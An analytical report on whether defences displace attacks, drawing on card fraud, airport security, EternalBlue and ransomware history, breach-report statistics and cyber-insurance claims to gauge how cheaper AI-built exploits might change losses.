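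Card figures also leave out any fraud that moved away from cards. In 2025 criminals took £576.4 million by tricking people into sending the money themselves. Some of this fraud may have replaced card fraud, but UK Finance has no comparable data from before 2020, so nobody can say how much. Scams that redirect a payment meant for a genuine recipient have fallen from over half of these losses in 2020 to under a quarter, while scams in which the victim believes in a fake seller, investment or romance have reached record levels. Banks can catch some redirected payments by checking the recipient's name, but that check does little when the victim trusts the fraudster.

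### Chip cards in the United States

American banks adopted chips about a decade later. Between 2015 and 2016, chip payments rose from 3.2% to 26.4% of in-person card spending, and counterfeit fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Over the same period, the number of fraudulent card payments rose from 63.5 million to 71.4 million. ABA Banking Journal reports that fraud across all card payments fell only slightly, from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100 spent, while the rate for card-not-present payments rose by more than three cents to 15.45 cents.

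This suggests a high diversion ratio, but the data cover a single year in which most in-person spending still used the magnetic stripe. The British figures looked worst three years after chip and PIN became mandatory and improved later, so one year of American data is weak evidence of the final result.

Chip cards may also have reduced the harm from data breaches. net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, a column by the journalist Wendy Grossman, describes a University of Michigan study of three large breaches. The cost of these breaches to consumers fell between 2008 and 2021. The researchers suggest that chip cards made the stolen data less useful, though they also think that later breaches added little to an already saturated black market.

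### Metal detectors at airports

Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. Enders and Sandler (*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 to see how international terrorists responded. Hijackings fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations.

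*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains that hijackings and kidnappings are close substitutes because both can bring ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity. The switch from hijackings to kidnappings was harmful, since kidnappings caused more casualties in the 1970s. Hijackings also rose again between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers turned to weapons that metal detectors couldn't find.

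CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises a review of five studies of airport security. On average, tighter screening led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period studied. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the total stayed the same. Four of the five studies covered the years between 1968 and 1988, so they are not independent tests.

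A simpler check is to compare yearly totals. In the table of international attacks in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003), the average was 377 a year in 1970–72 and 374 in 1973–75, which closely fits one-for-one substitution. Deaths rose from about 105 a year to 233 over the same periods. But attacks averaged 469 a year in 1976–78, so the result depends on when the comparison ends. Terrorism was also changing for many other reasons, and a few very deadly attacks can account for most of a year's deaths.

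Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, tested the same policy with a different database, looking only at groups that had attacked aircraft or airports before the detectors arrived. They found both displacement and its opposite, "diffusion of benefits", in which a defence also reduces attacks it wasn't meant to stop.

### What reviews of ordinary crime find

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly by checking whether better locks, lighting or cameras in one place push crime somewhere else. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests for it, and diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the measure's target, appeared in 27%. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than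 the reduction in crime, so the diversion ratio was well below 1.

Burglars' behavior explains part of the difference between burglary and terrorism. In interviews published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Offenders also tend to work in areas they know, and finding targets elsewhere takes effort and adds risk.

These reasons apply only partly to cyberattacks. A criminal can scan a company in another country as easily as one next door, and can buy access to it without knowing anything about the area. But an amateur trying a tool out of curiosity may well give up when it fails. The ratio is therefore likely to be higher for established ransomware groups, which have staff to pay and need a steady supply of victims, than for newcomers.

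The reviews also provide the least evidence on the kind of displacement that matters most here, when offenders change their methods, as an attacker does in moving from phishing to exploits. Most of the tests measured whether crime moved to nearby streets, and far fewer measured changes in method. Many of the studies also had short follow-up periods.

### EternalBlue

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing, which made it free for anyone to use. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, so the exploit worked only on machines without the fix.

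On 12 May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between computers. The US and British governments attribute it to North Korea. Within days, WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, hospitals and doctors' surgeries cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss run to $4 billion or more, but they rest on models of lost business, not a count of actual losses. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransom.

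WannaCry is also the closest thing to a controlled test of what happens when an exploit becomes easier to get. The security firm Symantec found almost identical versions from February to April 2017 that spread using stolen passwords and reached only a handful of organisations. The attackers and the ransomware were the same in May, and the main change was the exploit. The attackers might have found another way to spread it widely, but nearly all of the damage in May looks like harm that would not otherwise have happened.

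Before WannaCry, other criminals used EternalBlue to install software that secretly mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The computers ran slowly but remained usable. The same free exploit therefore caused very different losses depending on what the attacker wanted, which a count of infected machines would not have shown.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The US and British governments attribute it to Russia's military, which used it against Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion worldwide. The shipping company Maersk expected to lose up to $300 million, and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million.

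The leak was only one cause of the $10 billion in damage. The attackers got in through a supplier, using a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue, a related leaked exploit and stolen passwords, which let it reach even machines that had the fix. The attackers had already struck Ukraine in other ways, including its power grid, and would probably have attacked again without the leak. EternalBlue increased the damage, but nobody has been able to determine by how much.

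There is little sign that WannaCry or NotPetya replaced other attacks. If either had replaced attacks of similar size, losses elsewhere would have fallen by a matching amount in 2017, but no other campaign at the time was causing billions of dollars in losses. Two events are too few, though, to estimate how often a leaked exploit will lead to a disaster.

### How ransomware became profitable

Ransomware grew because getting paid became easier, not because networks suddenly became easier to break into. The first known case, in 1989, arrived on floppy disks, and victims were told to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. Later criminals asked for prepaid vouchers, which limited how much they could collect. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, also accepted Bitcoin. The US Justice Department cited an estimate that victims paid more than $27 million in CryptoLocker's first two months.

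Rented ransomware then split the work between developers, who write the software and often run the payment site, and partners known as affiliates, who break into companies and hand over a share of each ransom. Neither group needs the other's skills any longer. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024.

A higher payoff makes every method of entry more attractive. In the 1,000-firm example, criminals left 250 firms alone because a new exploit cost $50,000 and a victim brought in only $30,000. If the payoff doubles to $60,000, those firms become worth attacking even though the exploit still costs $50,000. Attacks rise from 750 to 1,000, and none of the increase is diversion.

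Ransomware changed who became a victim in a similar way. Before it, many organisations with weak security had little that a criminal could turn into money. A hospital's scheduling system, for example, is worth almost nothing to a thief who has to sell it, but the hospital will pay a great deal to get it back.

Some of the growth in ransomware still came from criminals switching from other crimes. The group FIN7, which had made its money by stealing card details from shops and restaurants, moved into ransomware around 2020, after chip cards had made that data less valuable. But British card losses stayed between £524 million and £672 million every year from 2016 to 2025, although they should have fallen if many fraudsters had made the same move. Online banking losses did fall, to their lowest since 2011, but better bank security could also explain that. Most of the harm from ransomware therefore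 appears to be additional, although this evidence comes from comparing separate statistics, not from tracking the criminals themselves.

Police action gives some idea of what happens when attacks become less profitable. Of 17 ransomware groups whose sites for publishing stolen data were active when police intervened, eight carried on, seven stopped and two returned under new names. Affiliates of a group that stops can join another, so this count may understate how many attacks continued.

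### What the cases share, and how AI differs

In all of these cases, attackers moved most readily to something that brought the same reward. Card thieves used copied magnetic stripes abroad, and terrorists who wanted hostages took them on the ground. When a change let attackers reach or profit from victims they couldn't before, as with WannaCry and ransomware, most of the harm was new. Attackers also took time to adjust. Counterfeit card fraud peaked about three years after chip and PIN became mandatory, and hijackers needed about five years to get past the detectors.

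Computer owners could permanently block EternalBlue by installing one fix because it exploited a single flaw, but AI can keep supplying exploits for new flaws, so owners have to keep installing fixes.

AI also makes several paths easier at once. It can write exploits and fraudulent emails, imitate voices, and help intruders who are already inside a network. That makes diversion harder to measure. In the earlier cases, researchers could detect it by comparing the path that changed with paths that had stayed roughly the same.

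Suppose that cheaper exploits lead to 300 more exploit attacks a year, and that 200 of these replace phishing attacks. The true diversion ratio is two-thirds, and cheaper exploits add a net 100 attacks. Now suppose that AI also makes phishing cheaper, adding 150 phishing attacks. Phishing falls by only 50 overall, so the ratio appears to be one-sixth. An analyst using that ratio would attribute 250 extra attacks to cheaper exploits, which caused only 100 of them.

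## How do breaches begin?

Nobody keeps records of computer break-ins like those British banks kept of fraud. The banks recorded each loss by type for decades, so researchers could see fraud move from one path to another. The nearest equivalent for break-ins is the statistics that a handful of security companies publish each year on how attackers first get in. In 2026 the best known of these ranked exploits above stolen passwords for the first time. Exploits becoming easier to develop could cause such a change, but the cases all date from before the 2026 jump in AI hacking ability, and the share of breaches that begin with exploits can rise for other reasons.

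### Where the figures come from

Verizon's contributors include its own investigators, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency, security firms, insurers and companies that handle ransom payments. A case normally needs at least seven recorded details, such as the type of attacker or the kind of harm, to be included. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Verizon counts a case as a breach only if someone definitely obtained data without permission. To work out how attackers got in, it excludes employees' mistakes and deliberate misuse by insiders, which leaves about 19,900 breaches.

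Mandiant bases its figures only on its own investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. The percentages cover the cases in which investigators could identify how the attackers first got in.

Both reports therefore describe a selected group of victims. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, points out that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor learned about it. If exploits began 31% of these breaches, that doesn't mean a company has a 31% chance of being breached through an exploit. Verizon puts its margin of error for breaches at 0.9 percentage points or less, but that accounts only for chance variation, not for breaches that contributors never learn about.

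Investigators also lose evidence because companies commonly delete their activity logs after 90 days. Kutscher describes spies who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days. These intruders favour routers and similar equipment, which attackers often enter with an exploit, so the cases with no known cause may include many that began with an exploit.

The "stolen credentials" category may include breaches that began another way. Mandiant typically uses it when the first sign of the intruder is a login with a valid password, but some of those passwords may have come from an earlier infection or phishing email that left no trace.

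Gaps like these can matter a lot. If investigators identify the way in for 70% of cases (an invented figure) and exploits account for 32% of those, exploits could have begun anywhere from 22% to 52% of all cases.

### The main figures

The table compares the last two editions of each report. The Verizon columns cover years ending in October, and the Mandiant columns cover calendar years.

| First way in | Verizon, 2023–24 | Verizon, 2024–25 | Mandiant, 2024 | Mandiant, 2025 |
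|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 20% | 31% | 33% | 32% |
| Stolen passwords | 22% | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: email only) | 16% | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| Live impersonation (Mandiant: by phone) | Not listed | 6% | Not listed | 11% |
| Access from other criminals | Not listed | Not listed | 8% | 10% |

Verizon's four methods account for 66% of the breaches in its data, so about a third began in some other way. In Mandiant's cases, compromised websites and malicious adverts account for 8%, insiders for 6%, suppliers for 5% and everything else for 13%. IBM's X-Force team, which also investigates break-ins, attributed 40% of its 2025 cases to exploits.

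Part of the fall in Verizon's figure for breaches that begin with stolen passwords comes from a change in categories. The 2026 edition lists live impersonation, which Verizon calls pretexting, as a separate way in for the first time, and many of those cases also involve a stolen password. Without the new category, the figure would have fallen from 22% to 16%.

Email phishing was already falling in Mandiant's data before 2024, from 22% in 2022 to 17% in 2023.

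### Why a share can rise without more attacks

Mandiant assigns each case one initial way in, so the shares add up to 100% and one can grow only if another shrinks. Verizon's shares for first entry work the same way, because they count only the earliest step that the evidence shows. Elsewhere in Verizon's report, a breach can count under several kinds of action, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

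In the 1,000-firm example, the exploit share rose only because attackers switched methods. A rise from 20% to 31% could also come from more exploit attacks or fewer attacks of other kinds, as these invented figures show.

| What happens | Exploit breaches | Other breaches | Total | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Exploit attacks grow and nothing else changes | 360 | 800 | 1,160 | 31% |
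| Attackers switch to exploits | 310 | 690 | 1,000 | 31% |
| Other attacks decline | 200 | 445 | 645 | 31% |

The number of victims rises by 160 in the first of these changes, stays the same in the second and falls by 355 in the third. The three can be distinguished only by the total, and totals in breach reports depend heavily on who sends in cases.

Verizon's total was the highest in the report's history, partly because it gained contributors and partly because it collected more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. One extortion group can use a single exploit against hundreds of companies, and each victim counts as a separate breach that began with an exploit. If Verizon missed more of these victims in earlier years, part of the rise from 20% to 31% comes from better collection. Verizon also warns that very common kinds of breach, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented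 because it has so many samples of them.

Phishing's share of breaches has barely moved in Verizon's data, even though criminals have been using AI to write more of their emails. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising their success rate. That may be right, but a flat share doesn't rule out an increase in successful phishing, because 16% would amount to more breaches if the total grew.

### Why the reports disagree

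Exploits have been the most common way in for six years in a row in Mandiant's data, and their share was almost the same in 2024 and 2025. In Verizon's data, they were the most common only in the 2026 edition, after their share rose 11 points. Both findings can be true because the two companies see different victims.

Organisations usually hire a firm like Mandiant for a serious intrusion. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant encountered in 2025, up from 8% a year earlier. Verizon also receives cases from police forces and insurers, and these probably include more small firms and simpler attacks. When Verizon added more victims of large campaigns, its mix of cases may have moved closer to Mandiant's, which would help to explain why their findings now almost agree.

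Mandiant and Verizon also count different things. Kutscher reports that Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 investigations, whereas Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody obtained data. Mandiant includes insiders, mostly North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities, while Verizon leaves insider misuse out of this calculation. Without the insiders, the exploit share in Mandiant's cases would be 34%.

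Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE identifier. It classifies SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input fields, as "other", although such attacks often use a flaw in the website's own code. A broader definition would raise the exploit share.

The gap on phishing is also partly a matter of definition. Verizon's phishing category includes text messages. Phishing and live impersonation together account for 22% of breaches in Verizon's data and 17% in Mandiant's, a much smaller gap than for phishing alone (16% and 6%).

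Geography may explain as much of the difference between the reports as definitions do. Exploits began 51% of Mandiant's 2025 cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, compared with 28% in the Americas. In Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, the share fell from 64% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. A change that large in one year probably reflects which cases Mandiant investigated more than how attackers behaved. IBM's 40% is well within this regional range, so it isn't good evidence that exploits were more common than the other two reports suggest.

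### Did slower patching cause the rise?

Verizon's main explanation is that organisations can't install fixes fast enough. To measure this, it uses the KEV catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Among more than 13,000 organisations, the results got worse on every measure:

| Flaws in the KEV catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
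| Fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Not fixed on any machine | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of flaws an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

Organisations patched more flaws in 2025 than in 2024. Verizon also analysed more than a billion records from the security firm Qualys, each covering one flaw on one machine. Owners fixed roughly 216 million of these within four weeks in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. But the number needing a fix rose from 296 million to 527 million, so the share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%.

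Between 60% and 70% of these flaws were still open after a week in every year from 2022 to 2025, despite new tools and more pressure from regulators. Verizon suggests this may be close to the fastest that large organisations can fix them. If so, a faster supply of exploits would reach many machines before the fixes did.

Slower patching probably contributed to the rise, since unpatched machines remain open to known exploits. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the exploit share was already growing while patching was getting faster. Patching improved in both 2023 and 2024, and was faster in 2024 than in any other year Verizon measured, yet the exploit share had reached 20% by the 2025 edition. Verizon says its data can show correlation but can't prove a cause.

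Few of the investigators blame AI. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to the patching backlog than to AI-assisted exploitation, though they expect new models to make the backlog worse. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and says the vast majority still came from human and organisational failures. Attackers did use AI in 2025, and Verizon's report includes data from Anthropic on how, but their use of it doesn't mean that AI caused the breaches.

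None of these reports can show how the strongest models affected victims. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, while Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The 31% and 32% figures are a baseline for the period before the jump in AI capability.

### Known flaws and zero-days

The exploit figures combine known flaws with zero-days, although cheaper exploits had very different effects for the two in the 1,000-firm example.

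If each flaw counts once, most of the flaws that attackers use are probably already public when the attacks begin. Verizon reports that in 2025, attackers had used 29% of KEV flaws before public disclosure, so about 71% had no known attack until the flaw was public. But this count gives a flaw that spies used against one ministry the same weight as one that criminals used against thousands of companies.

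Old flaws also stay in use. Sensors detected attacks on 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalogue over twelve months. Attackers targeted nearly half of those 991 on 96% of days on average, and only a fifth of that group dated from 2024 or 2025. This fits the work-averse attacker that Allodi and colleagues described, who keeps using an old exploit while it still brings in enough. The sensors recorded attempts, though, many of which fail.

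Zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a fix is available, look more important in Mandiant's cases. The three flaws its investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days. They were in SAP NetWeaver and Oracle E-Business Suite, which large companies use to run their finances and operations, and Microsoft SharePoint, which stores shared documents.

Once the flaw is known, other groups can start attacking it too. At least four groups probably attacked the SAP flaw before the fix came out in April 2025, and Google's analysts saw six more attack it afterwards. For SharePoint, at least two groups attacked before the fix and three after it. Faster patching could have stopped some of the nine later groups, but not the six that attacked before the fixes.

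Criminals used the Oracle flaw to break in and copy documents during the summer of 2025, then sent extortion emails in September. The malware they left on victims' servers was the one Mandiant saw most often that year, in about 3% of its investigations. One zero-day campaign can therefore visibly change a year's figures.

Kutscher also estimates that attackers first used a flaw a mean of seven days before its fix came out. A few flaws that spies used in secret for months can put the mean before the fix date, even if attackers start using the typical flaw weeks after the fix. The mean is therefore a poor guide to how long an ordinary company has to install a fix.

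### Which victims had other ways in?

The share of breaches that begin with exploits varies widely by victim. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that exploits began 38% of breaches in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud systems, which customers rent from a provider over the internet, exploits began only 6% of cases, behind phone impersonation at 23%, suppliers at 17%, stolen passwords at 16%, email phishing at 15% and insiders at 14%. The provider usually maintains much of the software, so attackers go after the customers' accounts instead. Making exploits easier to develop would probably help attackers less against a company that has moved most of its systems to the cloud than against a factory that runs its own servers.

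Many ransomware victims also seem to have been vulnerable through leaked passwords. Verizon compared a list of victims with records of leaked passwords and found that 73% had at least one leak within the year. Half of those had a leak in the 95 days before the criminals publicly named them. If the passwords still worked, attackers could often have got in without an exploit.

This is weaker evidence of overlap than it looks. Leaks are common even among ordinary organisations. In Verizon's data, the median was seven a year for small organisations and about 20 for large ones. Verizon didn't compare the victims with similar firms that had not been attacked. Many leaked passwords are also out of date or protected by a second proof of identity. But that protection often has gaps. In another Verizon dataset, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account on a rented cloud platform without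 it.

Attackers also use passwords after they get in. Stolen or misused passwords were the first way in for 13% of the breaches Verizon studied but played a part at some stage in 39%. Exploits were the first way in for 31% and played a part in 32%, so attackers seem to use them mainly to get in. Some later uses probably go unrecorded, because an exploit that raises an intruder's privileges inside a network can be hard to spot. Even so, making exploits easier to produce seems mostly to save attackers effort at the first step, and many of them will still need somebody's password to go further.

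## Which attacks cost victims the most?

Breach statistics weight every victim equally, so a firm that spends a day cleaning up one hijacked email account counts as much as one that loses its computers for a month. Insurers record what each incident cost. At one large cyber insurer, ransomware made up about a fifth of claims in 2025 and almost half of the cost. Fraud accounted for most of the rest, and criminals rarely need an exploit to commit it.

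### Frequency and severity

Insurers measure losses by frequency and severity. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost of a claim. Multiplying them gives the average loss per policy, including the many policies with no claims.

Cyber insurance claims can become more common while the loss per policy falls. Coalition, an insurer with more than 100,000 cyber policyholders in five countries, had 1.54 claims per 100 policies in 2025, up 3% from 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The average claim cost $116,000, down 19%, so the loss per policy fell roughly 17%, to about $1,790.

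Larger firms make claims more often and lose more per claim. Coalition's policyholders with more than $100 million in revenue made 5.72 claims per 100 policies, averaging $268,000 each. Those with less than $25 million made 1.21 claims per 100 policies, averaging $77,000. The larger firms' loss per policy was therefore about 16 times as high.

### Losses by type of claim

The table shows the cost of 100 typical claims, calculated from Coalition's 2025 figures as reported in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). The "everything else" row is the total minus the other three types.

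| Type of claim | Claims | Average cost | Total cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 31 | $27,000 | $0.8m | 7% |
| Funds transfer fraud | 27 | $141,000 | $3.8m | 33% |
| Ransomware | 21 | $262,000 | $5.5m | 47% |
| Everything else | 21 | $69,000 | $1.5m | 13% |
| All claims | 100 | $116,000 | $11.6m | 100% |

Coalition (2026) gives a higher average for ransomware, $269,000, in its press release, but the lower figure fits the detailed data better. Attacks that both encrypted and stole data made up 70% of ransomware claims and cost $299,000 on average. Theft alone and encryption alone each made up 15%, at $205,000 and $138,000. The weighted average of all three is about $261,000. Using the higher figure would raise ransomware's share of the cost by only about one percentage point.

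Email compromise is the most common type of claim, and it looks like the cheapest partly because of how claims are labeled. When a criminal uses a hijacked mailbox to redirect a payment, Coalition seems to count the claim as funds transfer fraud. About 52% of transfer fraud claims started this way, with an average loss of $112,000. Counting them as email compromise would give that category 45 claims averaging about $53,000, nearly twice the published average.

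Most transfer fraud depends on deceiving somebody. In 71% of transfer fraud claims, the criminals impersonated an executive, a supplier or a bank. In another 20%, they sent false instructions directly to the victim's bank. These claims cost more, averaging $218,000. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) links this kind of fraud to stolen login details.

Stronger logins have not forced these criminals to turn to exploits. Beazley Security, the security arm of the insurer Beazley, reports in its *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) that in about 53% of the email compromises it handled in the first quarter of 2026, the victim already required a second proof of identity for at least some email accounts. The criminals used fake login pages that captured the second proof along with the password.

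Fraud is also easier to undo than ransomware. At-Bay, another cyber insurer, reports in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) that criminals took an average of $285,000 in each fraud in 2025, but that its fraud claims cost only $123,000 on average. Recovered money probably explains part of the gap. Among victims who told At-Bay within three days, 70% got at least some of the money back, compared with 28% of those who waited 15 to 30 days.

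### How much of the cost begins with an exploit?

Attackers got in through software exploits in 38% of Coalition's ransomware cases, more than through any other method, and through stolen passwords in 27%. If the exploit cases cost the same on average as the other ransomware cases, they account for about $2.1 million of the $11.6 million in the table, or 18%.

That estimate leaves out any exploits in the "everything else" row and in the 35% of ransomware cases that began in some other way. Even if all those claims had started with an exploit, the total would be about 47%. The true figure is probably much closer to 18%, since the other ways in include phishing and malicious downloads.

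Attackers got in through email in 52% of At-Bay's claims, at an average cost of $109,000. They got in through remote access services, which let staff reach a company's network from elsewhere, in 24%, at an average cost of $433,000. By these figures, remote access accounts for about 53% of the cost of At-Bay's attack claims and email for 29%. Remote access attacks cost more because criminals who get in that way often deploy ransomware, while those who get in through email mostly commit fraud.

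Remote access equipment is also where exploits and stolen passwords are the most direct substitutes for each other. The most common type is the VPN, or virtual private network, which gives staff an encrypted connection to the company's network. Attackers got in through a VPN in 73% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, up from 38% in 2023, but that figure doesn't separate logins with stolen passwords from exploits of flaws in the device. Coalition found a VPN involved in 59% of the ransomware cases where investigators could confirm the technology.

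Other sources do separate them, but they disagree:

| Source | Ransomware cases | Began with an exploit | Began with a stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Claims in 2025 | 38% | 27% |
| Beazley Security | July to September 2025 | 23% | 48% (VPN only) |
| Beazley Security | January to March 2026 | Not given | 74% |
| Beazley Security | April to June 2026 | 19% at most | 67% |
| Sophos | Survey for its 2026 report | 18% | 23% |

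The 2025 Beazley figures come from Infosecurity Magazine. For the second quarter of 2026, Beazley Security attributes about 14% of cases to malware that users installed by mistake, which leaves at most 19% for exploits. Its investigators say the exploit share rises and falls with the zero-days criminals use in a given quarter.

Sophos (2026), a security company, surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware in the previous year. The share of attacks that began with an exploit was 14 points lower than in its previous survey. Half of the attacks began with malicious email or phishing, while At-Bay had no ransomware claims that began with email. Both could be describing the same attacks, since a victim may blame the phishing email that captured a password while investigators record the VPN where the criminals used it. Sophos also relies on what respondents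 remember or believe about the cause.

Using Sophos's 18% instead of Coalition's 38% would cut the exploit-related share of Coalition's total cost from 18% to about 9%. Chubb's figures also suggest a smaller role for exploits. The proportion of its claims that began with attackers exploiting a severe flaw fell from nearly 22% in 2022 to 9% in 2025.

These percentages cover only attacks that already begin with exploits. Exploits that are easier to develop could have a larger effect by reaching new victims or replacing stolen passwords. Replacing passwords could affect much of the money lost, because attacks that begin with remote access already account for more than half of At-Bay's attack losses.

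A change in how attackers get in could still raise the cost of each attack. Sophos found that 59% of ransom demands were for $1 million or more when criminals got in through a firewall flaw, compared with 48% of all demands. Sophos attributes this to the privileged access that a firewall gives an intruder. But larger companies may be more likely to have the kind of firewall that criminals exploit, and they receive larger demands however the attackers get in.

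### The Akira campaign

The ransomware group Akira accounted for more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. In the second half of the year it concentrated on firms with SonicWall remote access devices, whatever their size or industry. Two-thirds of its attacks came at night or on a weekend, and many took only minutes or hours from entry to encryption.

At-Bay's ransomware claims rose 53% between the first and second halves of the year. On its quarterly index, Akira's claims totaled about 21 in the first half and 102 in the second, while those of all other groups combined barely changed, from 124 to 122. Because the other groups' claims hardly fell, most of Akira's increase probably added to total claims rather than replacing theirs, unless those groups would otherwise have grown.

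Herley argued that attackers struggle to tell which targets are worth the effort. Akira seems to have solved much of this problem by looking for a device visible from the internet. The same campaign hit small firms, which might once have escaped notice. The average cost of a ransomware claim from firms with under $25 million in revenue rose 40% in a year, to $422,000.

It is less clear whether Akira needed an exploit. At-Bay describes "mass exploitation" of the devices, but the one Akira attack it recounts in detail began with stolen VPN passwords, and Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the campaign targeted login details. A group can therefore add many victims by finding an easy, repeatable way in, whether or not it involves a software flaw.

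### Who pays the ransom?

Among Coalition's customers hit by ransomware, 14% paid a ransom in 2025, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Carrier Management (2025). Coalition credits better backups, which let firms restore their systems without the criminals' help.

Other sources don't show the same fall. At-Bay's policyholders paid in 32% of cases with a demand, about the same as in 2024. In Sophos's survey, 48% of victims whose data criminals had encrypted paid, against a four-year average of 50%. Sophos's rate is higher partly because it leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything, whose victims have less reason to pay. Its respondents may also include firms without an insurer to advise them.

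Insurers also report opposite trends in the size of payments. At-Bay's average payment rose from $312,000 to $371,000 in a year. Cowbell, another cyber insurer, reports a fall of about 44% over several years, according to Risk & Insurance's *Ransom Payments Drop 44% Even as Cyber Claims Surge, Cowbell Reports*.

Ransoms are a small part of what ransomware victims lose. Among victims insured by Coalition, those who paid a ransom paid $355,000 on average. Spread across all the victims, that is about $50,000 each, or 19% of the average claim of $262,000. The same calculation for At-Bay gives about 23%. The rest of the money goes to investigators, lawyers, rebuilding systems and covering lost business.

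The $50,000 is also roughly the most a criminal could spend on an average Coalition victim without losing money, including the cost of negotiating and laundering the ransom. A $50,000 exploit would leave no profit if it worked on only one firm, but it would cost $500 per firm if it worked on 100. Exploits for widely used equipment can therefore be profitable even when most victims refuse to pay.

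Lost business makes the largest difference to the cost of an attack. At-Bay's ransomware claims averaged $510,000 when they included a payment for business interruption, meaning income lost while systems were down, and $168,000 when they didn't. Only about a third included such a payment, which implies an overall average of roughly $280,000. At-Bay reports a much higher average of $508,000, probably because that figure includes its estimate of costs still to come on open claims.

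That may also explain why At-Bay's average ransomware claim costs nearly twice as much as Coalition's. At-Bay's average rose 16% in 2025, while Coalition's fell 19%. Coalition warns that "ransomware claims often take time to develop" and expects its figures to change, according to Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* (2026). Some of Coalition's drop may disappear as lawsuits and recovery bills arrive.

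### Losses reported to the FBI

Break-ins account for an even smaller share of losses in the FBI's figures, which cover individuals as well as firms. Victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than a year earlier, in just over a million complaints. Phishing and related impersonation was the most common complaint, at 19% of the total, but caused only 1% of losses. Email compromise made up about 2% of complaints and 15% of losses, averaging about $123,000 per complaint.

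The FBI classifies data breaches, ransomware, malware, networks of hijacked computers, and phone number takeovers as cyber threats. Together, these five crimes cost victims $518 million, or 2.5% of all reported losses. Personal data breaches, which the FBI lists separately, cost another $1.3 billion, and some of them may have begun with an exploit.

The ransomware total, which the FBI calls artificially low, comes from 3,611 complaints with an average loss of about $9,000. If each had cost as much as Coalition's average claim, the total would be about $946 million, and the five crime types would make up about 7% of all losses. Email compromise would still cost more than three times as much as ransomware. The gap could be smaller, because many ransomware victims never complain to the FBI, and the total excludes those who contact a local field office directly.

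### What insurance claims leave out

Coalition's policyholders are mostly small. Larger firms make few claims but account for much of the money. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) pools 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, and 98% came from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue. Only 0.7% of those claims cost $5 million or more, compared with 24% of the larger companies' claims. The larger companies accounted for 51% of insured losses, according to Insurance Insider US's *Large companies make up 2% of cyber claims*. A few costly cases can therefore change the total substantially, and an exploit that helps attackers reach one very large company could matter more than hundreds that help them reach small ones.

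The largest losses also depend on factors other than the attack, such as the risk of lawsuits. Among Chubb's American policyholders with at least $1 billion in revenue, the average claim doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Chubb cites lost business and the cost of privacy and data-breach lawsuits as reasons. It finds that costs are lower in Europe and Britain, largely because such lawsuits are rare there. The same break-in can therefore lead to a much larger insured loss in the United States.

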